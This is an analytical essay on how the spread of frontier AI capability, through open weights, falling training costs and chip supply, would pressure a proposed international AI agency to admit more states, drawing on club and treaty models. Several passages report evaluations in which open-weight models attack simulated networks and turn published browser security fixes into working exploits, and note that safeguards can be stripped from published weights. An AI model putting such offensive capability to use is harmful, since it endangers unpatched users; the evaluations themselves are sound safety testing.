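# How the Spread of Frontier AI Capability Would Change Pressure to Enlarge an International AI Agency

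## Why an AI agency's membership depends on who can build frontier AI

An international AI agency would be an organisation of states that sets limits on the most capable AI systems and checks whether its members comply. No such agency exists. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders, none of them American or Chinese, asked UN members to explore an oversight body. A few weeks later, in October 2026, around 400 scientists called for one, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The United States and China have so far discussed smaller measures, mainly a hotline for AI incidents and an exchange of testing practices. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits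 Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Suppose two or three leading states agree that no developer on their soil will train a system that can, for example, break into well-defended computer networks without human help, and they let each other's inspectors into their data centres. Each gives up products, military uses and some secrecy. The bargain makes sense because the only other states able to build such a system have accepted the same limits. Then developers in a fourth state learn to build one. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and this state has not, so its companies can sell products that the members have given up. By the time a tenth state can build such a system, the inspectors are visiting only a small share of the places where the forbidden training could happen. The members can admit the newcomers, put pressure on them, or accept that the limits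 will stop serving their purpose.

How much the newcomers matter depends on what the agency does. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists the functions such a body might take on: setting safety standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance through audits and licences, and controlling inputs such as chips. It assigns benefit-sharing to a separate institution, which would buy or build advanced systems and distribute them, partly because access could reward states that accept the rules. Monitoring could be as light as self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement, or as heavy as inspections of large data centres, modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks nuclear material. A tenth state that ignores the rules would do little harm to an agency that only publishes standards,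 but a great deal to one that forbids its members to build something.

Founders also have to choose between a club and a universal body. Any state may join a universal body on the terms in its charter, including states with no AI industry. In a founding club, the states that lead in AI capability write the first rules and later decide whom to admit. Ho and colleagues see an advantage in starting small when risks are urgent, because a few frontier states can decide faster than many. They also warn that a club may find it harder to enlist other countries later. They do not explain why, but it is probably because latecomers inherit limits they had no part in writing, set at levels that suited states already ahead. Current American policy also makes a universal regulator unlikely. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the United States opposed a global regulatory body while preparing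 its own talks with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). If an agency with real powers is created, it seems more likely to begin as a small club.

### Four things that can spread

A state can acquire AI capability in several ways, and each creates different problems for the agency. The mildest case is using a model that stays on its developer's servers. The developer can charge for each query, block misuse and cut off customers, and governments can cut off customers too. In 2026 US export controls forced Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to take its latest models offline, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, complained of a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. This kind of spread creates only a new user, and an agency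 that binds the developer's home state already has some control over what that user can do. But the user now has a reason to want a seat. A memo described by Uppsala University (2026) says that a state adopting foreign frontier AI risks restrictions on the service, selective withholding of the best capabilities, theft of its data, and having no control over the values built into the systems.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control of the model, because anyone with enough hardware can run it, remove its safeguards and pass on copies. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes such a release as "irreversible proliferation". Stealing a closed model's weights has much the same effect for the thief. The recipient can use that model permanently and supply it to others, though it may have no idea how to train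 the next one. Admitting the recipient to the agency would not take the weights back. The state worth admitting is the one whose developers publish the weights, and it can matter a good deal even if its models trail the best.

A newcomer becomes a rival only if it can train AI near the frontier. Pilz and colleagues use a simple model to explain how this ability spreads. They write an AI system's performance as a function of the money spent on computing power for training, *p* = *f*(*i*). Better chips and algorithms raise *f* every year. The "access effect" is the resulting fall in the cost of reaching a given performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is the rise in the performance that a given sum buys. The largest investor therefore reaches a new capability first. Middling investors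 can afford it some time later, and eventually individuals can too. Meanwhile, the same improvements have taken the largest investor well beyond that capability, so it stays ahead.

Pilz and colleagues first assume constant budgets in their model, then relax that assumption. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others, which widens the gap. States can also change their budgets by joining forces, and the Uppsala memo proposes that mid-sized economies pool computing power, energy, talent and data to develop their own competitive frontier models. If that worked, a rival would appear sooner than we would expect from any one member's spending.

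Control of inputs, above all chips, can also spread. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, but chips are physical goods. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes chips the input governments can best control. It points out that a big training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, that sellers can refuse to deliver chips and officials can count those delivered, and that a few firms dominate the key steps of production. A state that hosts one of those firms is a supplier even if nobody there trains a notable model. The United States already treats such states as a group. In November 2026 it and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US,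 nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). "SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI. The declaration commits the signatories to work together against theft and smuggling but sets no limits on what they may build.

### Reasons to widen, and ways to respond

A capable outsider is a state outside the club that can build or supply what the club controls. Its appearance causes *leakage*, the loss of control when a restricted activity or supply moves to non-members. A developer barred from a large training run in a member state can do the run in a capable outsider, and a buyer turned away by one chip maker can look for another. Sastry and colleagues count diversion, evasion, circumvention and decoupling among the ways controls on computing power could fail. Leakage grows with the number and ability of outsiders because restricted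 activities and supply can move only to states capable of them.

*Legitimacy pressure* is the harm to a club when other states see it governing them without giving them a say. Even a state that can't build frontier AI and rents all its AI from abroad is affected by the club's decisions and can complain about them at the UN. China raised an objection of this sort to the supply-chain declaration. VOA paraphrased a foreign ministry spokesperson as saying that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI. How much such complaints hurt the members depends on what they need from the complaining states, such as markets, votes or consent to inspections.

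Leakage and legitimacy pressure give members reasons to widen the club, and members can respond with supplier co-optation or coercion. *Supplier co-optation* means admitting a state that can supply the controlled technology in order to bind its exports to the club's rules. The drawback for existing members is that another state gets a voice in every decision and, where there are inspections, another government can look into their data centres. *Coercion* means using trade bans, sanctions, denial of access or threats to pressure states to join or obey. Ho and colleagues suggest that states might refuse imports of AI from countries the agency has not certified, much as they keep out flights from jurisdictions that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization. They also suggest making access to AI technology or computing power conditional on participation, which both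 rewards joining and penalises staying out.

Members of an AI agency can use coercion to make an outsider join, or to keep it too weak to need admitting. American chip controls on China have so far looked like the second. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, and that Chinese buyers were ordering few of them while they tried to build their own chip industry (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind", though he has an interest in saying so. Even if he is right, members can no longer use chip controls to coerce a state once it builds its own supply.

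*Bypass* follows if the response fails or comes too late. Capable states pursue their aims through rival bodies, separate deals or no body at all, and the agency's rules stop mattering. This can happen without any member leaving. A partnership of mid-sized economies might apply to join the agency as a bloc, or it might write its own safety rules and sell to whomever the agency turns away. Founders can bypass the agency too. If it became slow after enlarging, its two strongest members could go back to settling matters between senior officials, which is largely how Washington and Beijing communicate about AI incidents now.

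Pressure to enlarge the agency can come from members who want a particular outsider to join or from outsiders who want to enter, and these will often be different outsiders. Members most want to bind a state with a strong AI developer, but that state may have the least reason to join because it benefits from their restraint while it stays out. A state that only uses AI may badly want a seat, for the sake of access and a say in the rules, but admitting it would not stop any leakage. Enlargement should be easiest when both sides want it, for instance when a chip-making state wants assured access to frontier models. If only the members want it, they have to offer inducements or use coercion. Outsiders that members don't want to admit have to find a way to make refusal harmful to the members, and user states have few ways to do this on their own.

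### Frontier mandates and threshold mandates

How many capable outsiders appear, and how quickly, depends heavily on what the agency governs. It could govern the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at any given time, a standard that rises as AI improves. Or it could govern a threshold capability, meaning a fixed level of ability that its members judge dangerous no matter who reaches it or how far the frontier has advanced.

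*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, projected how many notable models would exceed a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations in training) and how many would be near the frontier. The first model in its data to exceed the fixed threshold was Grok-3, from the American company xAI, in February 2025. The median projection was about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. It was only 11 in the year 2030 for models that use more than a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run, a reasonable stand-in for the frontier. The projections vary widely, but in all three scenarios far more models exceed the fixed threshold than the moving one. The conservative scenario has 61 models over the fixed threshold by 2030 and 3 a year near the frontier, and the aggressive scenario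 has 528 and 56.

These are counts of models, but an agency admits states. Two hundred models could come from three countries, so the number of states with a claim to membership will grow more slowly than the number of models. However, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, by the estimates that Ho and colleagues cite. At that rate, a system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $100 million in two years and $10 million in four, and would by then fall well below any fixed FLOP threshold. An agency that wanted to govern that capability would have to keep lowering its threshold, which would bring more developers under its rules each time.

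Founders who want a small membership could limit the agency to frontier capabilities, but whether that is safe depends on how well defence works. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their stronger models to protect everyone against weaker ones, for example by finding and repairing software flaws before others exploit them. If so, the agency could stop overseeing capabilities once they fall behind the frontier. But Pilz and colleagues doubt that this holds in biology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for a biological agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. Such a capability would stay dangerous even when it was no longer at the frontier, and the agency would have to extend its oversight to each state that acquired it.

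The frontier option has a further difficulty, because leaders stay ahead of followers only while they keep advancing. Pilz and colleagues point out that when performance reaches a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so smaller developers catch up. They mean technical and practical ceilings, but a ceiling set by treaty should have the same effect. If the agency's limits held its members at some level, that level would become a fixed threshold, which outsiders could approach at a slightly lower cost each year. An agency that stopped the frontier from advancing would therefore face the same membership problem as a threshold agency, while one that only inspected and licensed the leaders as they advanced could stay small for longer.

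Nobody has yet observed an AI agency with inspection powers, so the evidence on whether one could expand its membership in time relies on analogy or assumption. Measurements of the lag between leaders and followers indicate how long the founders would have. Formal models of clubs can be used to calculate when the gains from an extra member outweigh the losses, but the models assume those gains and losses, which nobody has measured for AI. The record of what governments did as nuclear, missile and other controlled technologies reached new states is long, while the record of AI bodies that have admitted members since 2025 is much shorter. Several proposals for an agency include membership clauses, but no government has yet had to apply them.

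## Measurements of how fast frontier AI capability spreads

Researchers measure the lag by testing a follower's new model and finding when the leaders' models first did as well. In most published figures, the followers are open-weight models and the leaders are closed ones. The lag therefore shows how soon a capability that one company controls becomes available to any state with enough hardware, not how far a third country trails when it trains its own systems. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, and China would probably be among the agency's founders.

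### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI takes its figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assume that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve in *C* − *D* that passes through 50% when *C* equals *D*. They fit these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models took several of the same tests, the fit can rank two models that have no test in common.

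Epoch AI found that, between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or by 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had estimated the lag at three months and 7 points. Early lags were longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that more than a year passed between GPT-4 and the first open-weight model to match it, Meta's Llama 3 405B.

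A single model's lag is very uncertain. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But Epoch AI's range for that score runs from 148, which is below the score of the then eight-month-old GPT-5, to 159, which is above that of GPT-5.5, released the same week. Averaging over several models reduces the uncertainty, though a change from three months to four could still be noise. Developers can also tune models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, in which case a measured lag of four months would really be seven or eight. Part of that difference may come from outside companies that host open models badly.

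An agency that controls dangerous capabilities would care more about hacking than about an average over all benchmarks. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated how far open-weight models lag closed ones in hacking alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for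 open models released between January and September 2025. The tests used simulated networks without defenders, and AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, which probably understates their ability slightly.

AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. Within weeks, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), provided an early test by examining Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but completed an average of 17 of the simulated network's 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. The evaluators also asked it to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into attacks. Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, while the best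 American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. By October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag of the top open model, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

A lag can be measured only for a capability level that followers have already reached, so a large jump by the leaders doesn't change the figure until somebody matches it. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months. By then the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was 9 points ahead of both. Four to seven months is a fair estimate of how long open models have recently taken to match ordinary advances, and founders should expect unusually large ones to take longer.

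### The access and performance effects in later data

In a 2023 model, Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, which brings followers to a level leaders have already reached, from a performance effect, which takes leaders to a new one. They adapted the model from earlier work by Tucker and colleagues on training data. Epoch AI's later estimates fit both effects. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It scored 148, two points below GPT-5, which had come out less than six months earlier and had used, on Epoch AI's admittedly speculative estimate, about eleven times as much computing power. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, which scored almost 154.

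The performance effect is harder to estimate, but Ho, Denain and colleagues offer a rough figure. On their scale, the frontier has risen by about 0.55 units a year. Better algorithms alone would have raised the score of a developer with constant training compute by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. So a state that never enlarged its training runs would still improve at roughly half the leaders' pace. It would fall further behind every year but still reach capability levels that the leaders had reached earlier, any of which might be a threshold that the agency cares about.

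We can also use the model to predict a lag. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the leaders' effective computing power grows 15-fold a year. A follower that always has a tenth of the leaders' computing power would then be ten months behind. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, it would be eight months behind. A four-month lag is shorter than either, so unless the benchmarks overstate the followers' capability, followers are getting help that the basic model leaves out.

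Pilz and colleagues name some of that help: leaks, employees who change companies, published weights, and theft of weights by competitors or states. Followers can also train their models on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, a technique known as distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability, but it doesn't take the follower's model past its teacher, and it works only while followers can query the teacher. Members could slow it by keeping their best models off the market. Those models could still be stolen, which would leave the thief with almost no lag.

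Some efficiency gains, however, help followers less than leaders. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that companies now keep their best methods secret and that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large training runs. The Epoch AI essay describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of 6.3 for a run of 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 for a run 30 times larger. If the same holds at today's scales, which are many orders of magnitude beyond the experiment, a small state that adopts a published method will gain less from it than the leaders did.

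### How much cheaper a fixed capability gets each year

How soon a tenth state can train a dangerous system depends largely on how fast the compute needed to train one falls. Published estimates of this decline range from about 3x to about 60x a year, partly because they measure different things.

The lowest estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3. The estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a mass of text. Much recent progress has come in later stages, such as training models to reason before they answer.

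Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate about 6x. They first used families of models with a common training recipe to find how much extra compute improves capability. They then credited better algorithms and data with any improvement at the frontier that extra compute could not explain. But they had only three families, all of them Meta's Llama models, and the estimate ranged from 1x to 50x depending on the family. They were suspicious of the family that gave the highest figures but kept it in.

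Aaron Scher tried to measure the fall in a follower's compute needs more directly than either of these estimates does. His 2025 analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, was for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), some of whose researchers have proposed an international agreement to restrict AI training. For each of several capability levels, he plotted the smallest amount of compute that had yet reached it and measured how quickly that minimum fell. The median rate was 16x a year, and an average weighted by his judgement of which levels had the best data was about 60x. Both figures include gains from distillation and the later stages of training, as a measure of catch-up should.

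One critic objected that the method's detailed results ranged from about 1x to more than 19,000x per year, and that models using unusually large amounts of compute, such as xAI's Grok 3, made later models look efficient. When Scher removed two of these models, the weighted figure fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The critic agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up. Scher expected about 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x, and the Epoch AI essay estimates 10x, with an interval from 2x to 50x.

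Suppose a capability first takes 10^26 FLOP to train. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, it takes log 100 / log *g* years to fall 100-fold, to 10^24 FLOP. That is 4.2 years at 3x, 2.6 years at 6x, 1.7 years at 16x and 1.1 years at 60x. States limited by money would wait less, because hardware is also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a yearly gain of 1.3x in operations per dollar, which means that even at 3x, the cost would fall 100-fold in 3.4 years. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) puts the cost of a 10^23 FLOP run at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so a 10^24 FLOP run should cost at least a few million. Almost any government that could find the engineers could afford that.

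The catch-up rates suit this question best because they include every kind of help a follower gets, but they are the least reliable. At the Epoch AI essay's best guess of 10x a year, the 100-fold fall takes two years.

The rate may also differ between skills. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, examined about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score attainable with a given pretraining budget. On four of six benchmarks, that score barely changed between model generations, while in mathematics it kept rising. This is hard to reconcile with 16x gains in every skill. If an agency governed several capabilities, new states might therefore reach them years apart.

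### Where the developers, computing power and chips are

There doesn't seem to be a published count of states that host near-frontier developers. Poleg's chart, which divides the training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models by country, is the closest substitute. In August 2026 the United States and China accounted for nearly all of that compute. The database is incomplete, but the same two countries lead the rankings, with American companies producing the strongest closed models and Chinese companies the strongest open ones. By this evidence, two states host near-frontier developers and no other state is close to doing so.

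More countries have models further from the frontier. Scher's analysis includes a very small version of EXAONE 4.0, by the South Korean company LG. In 2025 it matched a level that Llama 3.1 405B, with over 300 times as many parameters, had reached a year earlier. Scher's critic could not explain that result, and good scores on familiar tests may account for some of it. Still, the access effect would lead us to expect a third country to reach an old level at low cost, as happened here.

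Computing power is almost as concentrated as development. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's chart based partly on Epoch AI's data, gives the United States about 75% of the world's frontier AI computing power, China 15%, the European Union under 5% and everyone else 5%. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power in leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. The two sources probably count different things. Epoch AI assigns a chip to its owner's home country even if the data centre is abroad, and it omits smuggled chips, as its *AI Chip Owners* explains. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia.

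The ability to make the chips has spread least of all. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A few suppliers also dominate the supply of the machines that print the circuits and the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The main challenger, China's Huawei, may be losing ground. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that new ways of making semiconductors have taken decades to mature.

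### How far high costs limit the number of capable states

The two leaders will probably remain the only leaders at the frontier for the next few years. A newcomer would have to match training budgets that grow fivefold a year, and ownership of the chips is becoming more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An optimist could conclude that the agency will never face much pressure to enlarge, but this evidence covers only the frontier.

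The argument is much weaker for a fixed capability, because reaching one depends on how many chips a state has, however small its share. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, and says it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. One per cent of that is 171,000 chips. Barnett says a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, so a state with one per cent of the total could attempt a very large training run today if it gathered its chips in one place. If it kept that share, at that growth rate it would have about three times as many chips a year later, and a given capability would by then need only a fraction of the original compute. Because chip production is concentrated, the members could prevent this by refusing to sell, but they would have to refuse many states that now buy chips freely, including some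 whose cooperation they need.

Barnett points out that a few chips can run a system that took tens of thousands to train. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. In October 2026 it reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on users who had not yet received the update, at roughly $1,000 for each release attacked. The model can be downloaded, so people in any country can try the same thing.

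A frontier agency could therefore begin with the United States and China and face little pressure from new developers for some time. The outsiders it most needed would be states that host chip suppliers, some of which already coordinate with Washington. A threshold agency would have trouble much sooner, because a member's own companies could publish a model that crossed the threshold and so give every outsider the capability within months. If the members agreed not to publish such models and protected them from theft, outsiders would have to train their own. On the estimates above, the compute they need would fall 100-fold in one to four years.

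Even then, as the limit on training compute came down, the members would have to inspect ever smaller clusters of chips. Barnett thinks limiting training compute would probably become infeasible at some point if algorithms kept improving, for instance once a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Admitting more states would give inspectors access to more clusters, but a threshold agency still needs the states whose companies publish weights to join first.

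## Formal models of when a club gains by admitting outsiders

Followers can reach a fixed capability within a few years, so members of a threshold agency would repeatedly have to decide whether to admit more states. Economists and political scientists have modelled similar decisions for swimming pools, environmental treaties and nuclear weapons. Nobody built these models for AI, but we can use them to work out which conditions favour a larger club. In several of them, the club stops growing or leaves more states out as more states become capable, so the spread of capability may not justify a larger club.

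### Outsiders who do no harm, and outsiders who benefit from staying out

In "An Economic Theory of Clubs" (1965), the economist James Buchanan sought to explain goods between the purely private, which one person or family uses, and the purely public, which everybody shares. His example was a swimming pool. As Essential Scholars (2023) explains, extra members reduce each member's share of the cost, but people also care how many others use the pool. The best number of members depends on the size of the pool, and the best size depends on the number of members, so Buchanan solved for both at once.

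Suppose an agency's inspection office costs 100 a year, split equally among *n* members. Suppose also that each state in the club causes delay and lost secrecy that harm every member by the equivalent of 4 a year. Each member's total burden is then 100/*n* + 4*n*, which is lowest, at 40, with five members. A sixth member would raise it to 40.7. If the office cost 200 because there were more data centres to inspect, the best size would be seven.

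This calculation leaves out the number of capable outsiders, because people who can't join a swimming pool do its members no harm and can build their own. An agency's inspection office is like the pool, but the control it provides is different because outsiders share the benefit and can also destroy it. In *Which Goods Should Be Public*, a 1968 chapter on Econlib, Buchanan distinguished how indivisible a good's benefits are from how large a group they cover. The benefits of controlling a dangerous AI capability would be highly indivisible and cover a large group, so his theory of clubs is useful for analyzing the cost of running the agency but of little use for assessing the danger of leaving states out.

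Scott Barrett's models deal with benefits that members can't withhold from outsiders. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he asks which treaties states would keep when no third party can enforce them. Such a treaty is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

A simplified version shows why these treaties tend to be small. In it, a state that restrains itself loses 5 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 2. A state acting alone has a net loss of 3, and two acting together have a net loss of 1 each, but three have a net gain of 1 each. None of the three will leave, because the other two would then give up restraint and the leaver would lose its gain. No fourth state will join, because it already receives 6 without restraining itself, and joining would gain it only 2 more while losing it 5. The treaty has three members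 whether there are ten states or a hundred, although full cooperation would give each state 15 in the first case and 195 in the second.

Barrett similarly found, using two more general models, that treaties do little good when many countries share the resource. In one model, states meet repeatedly and can punish a cheat by suspending their own restraint. The threat has to survive renegotiation, meaning that the punishers must not prefer to forgive the cheat and start again. That becomes harder as the group grows, because punishers who suspend their restraint also lose the benefit of one another's restraint.

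In these models, the spread of capability creates free-riders who do not want to join. Barrett (1999) counts the ozone layer, migratory tuna and pollution of the Black Sea among the problems that resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone ends up worse off because each side pursues its own interest. An agreement to limit AI would have much the same structure if outsiders could profit from the members' restraint.

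Barrett also modelled bans on trade with non-members, like the one in the ozone treaty. Such a ban can reverse the result, but only if enough states are already members. As in the example above, joining leaves a state 3 worse off before trade is counted. But trade between any two states is now worth 0.5 to each, and members refuse to trade with outsiders. In a world of ten states with eight in the club, an outsider that joins regains 4 in trade with the members and loses 0.5 in trade with the last outsider. The net trade gain of 3.5 exceeds the loss of 3, so it joins, and the last outsider follows. If the club has seven members, joining gains only 2.5 in trade, so the outsider stays away. A treaty can deal with this by taking effect only after enough states have signed.

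If there are twenty states, a club of eight attracts nobody, because an outsider that joined would regain 4 in trade with members but lose 5.5 in trade with the eleven other outsiders. The club would need thirteen members before the next state wanted to join. The more capable outsiders there are, the more they can offer one another and the less a ban hurts them. AI club members would therefore need to hold something that outsiders can't supply to each other, and advanced chips are currently the best candidate.

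### Wide membership or strict rules

Even if a ban or a payment can bring states in, the rules may be weaker as a result. Thompson and Verdier describe the usual trade-off in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*. A treaty with many parties is hard to enforce unless its terms are mild enough for the most reluctant of them. An AI agency could have many members if it asked only for annual reports, but would probably have few if it required every member to accept surprise inspections of its data centres.

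Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) point out in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that many international organisations start with far fewer members than they eventually have. They argue that starting small can be rational, because founders can get deeper cooperation if they begin with committed states and admit others in sequence than if they begin with everybody.

Suppose five states prefer rules with a strictness of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 on some scale. If all five found a body together and decide by majority, they will settle on 6, the middle preference. If the three strictest start alone, they will settle on 8. The state that prefers 4 may still join at 8 if membership brings it something else, such as access to frontier models. Relaxing the rules would then take three votes out of four, and only two members would want to. But if the state that prefers 2 also joins, three of the five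 members will vote to go down to 6, and the founders will lose the extra strictness they gained by starting small. They could have prevented this by requiring four votes out of five for any change to the rules.

A rising number of outsiders makes that protection more important. It also weakens the argument in another way, because founders who admit states in sequence need to choose the order. When a capability spreads, the next state to acquire it may be the least committed, and the club may have to deal with that state before more willing ones have anything to control.

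The trade-off is milder under some conditions. According to Thompson and Verdier, Barrett argued in 2003 that full participation is possible if every new member lowers the others' costs of compliance and side payments divide those costs fairly. They credit Gilligan (2004) with showing that the trade-off disappears if members need not all accept the same obligations. An AI agency could, for example, require a state with chip factories to control exports, and a state whose developers publish weights to test models before release, without asking either to do both. Different obligations would be harder to defend if they let the founders keep what newcomers had to give up.

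### Which states to pay, threaten or leave out

*Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) models a founder, representing the nuclear powers, that wants other states to give up nuclear weapons and can offer each state different terms. Each of these states has one local rival. If only one of the rivals acquires weapons, it gains *z* minus the weapons' cost *c*, and the other loses *z*. If both acquire them, each loses *c*. The founder can pay a state *a* for joining, impose a sanction *d* for staying out, and threaten a further penalty *s* for joining and then cheating.

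A state whose rival has disarmed gets *a* by joining, or *z* − *c* − *d* by staying out and arming, so the smallest payment that will induce it to join is *a* = *z* − *c* − *d*. With *z* = 6, *c* = 2 and *d* = 1, that payment is 3. If weapons become cheaper and *c* falls to 1, it rises to 4. States with intense rivalries require larger payments at every stage, and the founder will leave out any state whose required payment exceeds what its restraint is worth.

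Coercion also makes cheating harder to deter, because it brings in states that would rather have stayed out. If a cheat escapes detection with probability *q*, the penalty needed to deter it is (*z* − *c*)*q*/(1 − *q*) + *d*. With the original numbers and *q* = 0.5, this penalty is 5. Doubling the sanction for staying out from 1 to 2 cuts the payment from 3 to 2 but raises the required penalty to 6. An AI agency that used chip bans to force states to join would therefore need better inspections than one whose members joined willingly.

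Verdier then asks whether the founder should offer one treaty to all or a separate deal to each. Suppose five states would join for offers worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. A single treaty that attracts them all has to offer 5 to each, or 25 in total, though four of them would have accepted less. Separate deals cost only 15, but the founder has to negotiate five times instead of once. If each negotiation costs more than 2.5, the single treaty is cheaper. Separate deals in effect set individual prices, which was also Buchanan's aim. *Retrospectives*, an article on the history of his theory, explains that he invented clubs so that each person could pay exactly what he wanted for a shared good.

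The best policy in Verdier's model usually combines a treaty with separate deals for some states. States that would lose little by complying join on the treaty's terms. Verdier puts Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Morocco and Sweden, which had considered building a bomb, in this group. States that would lose more also get a separate deal. South Korea, for example, gave up buying a plant that could extract plutonium because the United States threatened to cut off reactor fuel and equipment and promised to keep its troops in the country. States that would lose a great deal stay outside and face sanctions. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside and, at least in principle, faced sanctions.

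The model implies that the spread of capability makes the regime less inclusive. When weapons become cheaper, every state's price rises, and for more states that price exceeds the value of including them. Pilz and colleagues' access effect, the falling cost of reaching a given level of AI performance, is a fall in *c*. If Verdier is right, members of a threshold agency would become more selective as training became cheaper, even though they would want to restrain more states.

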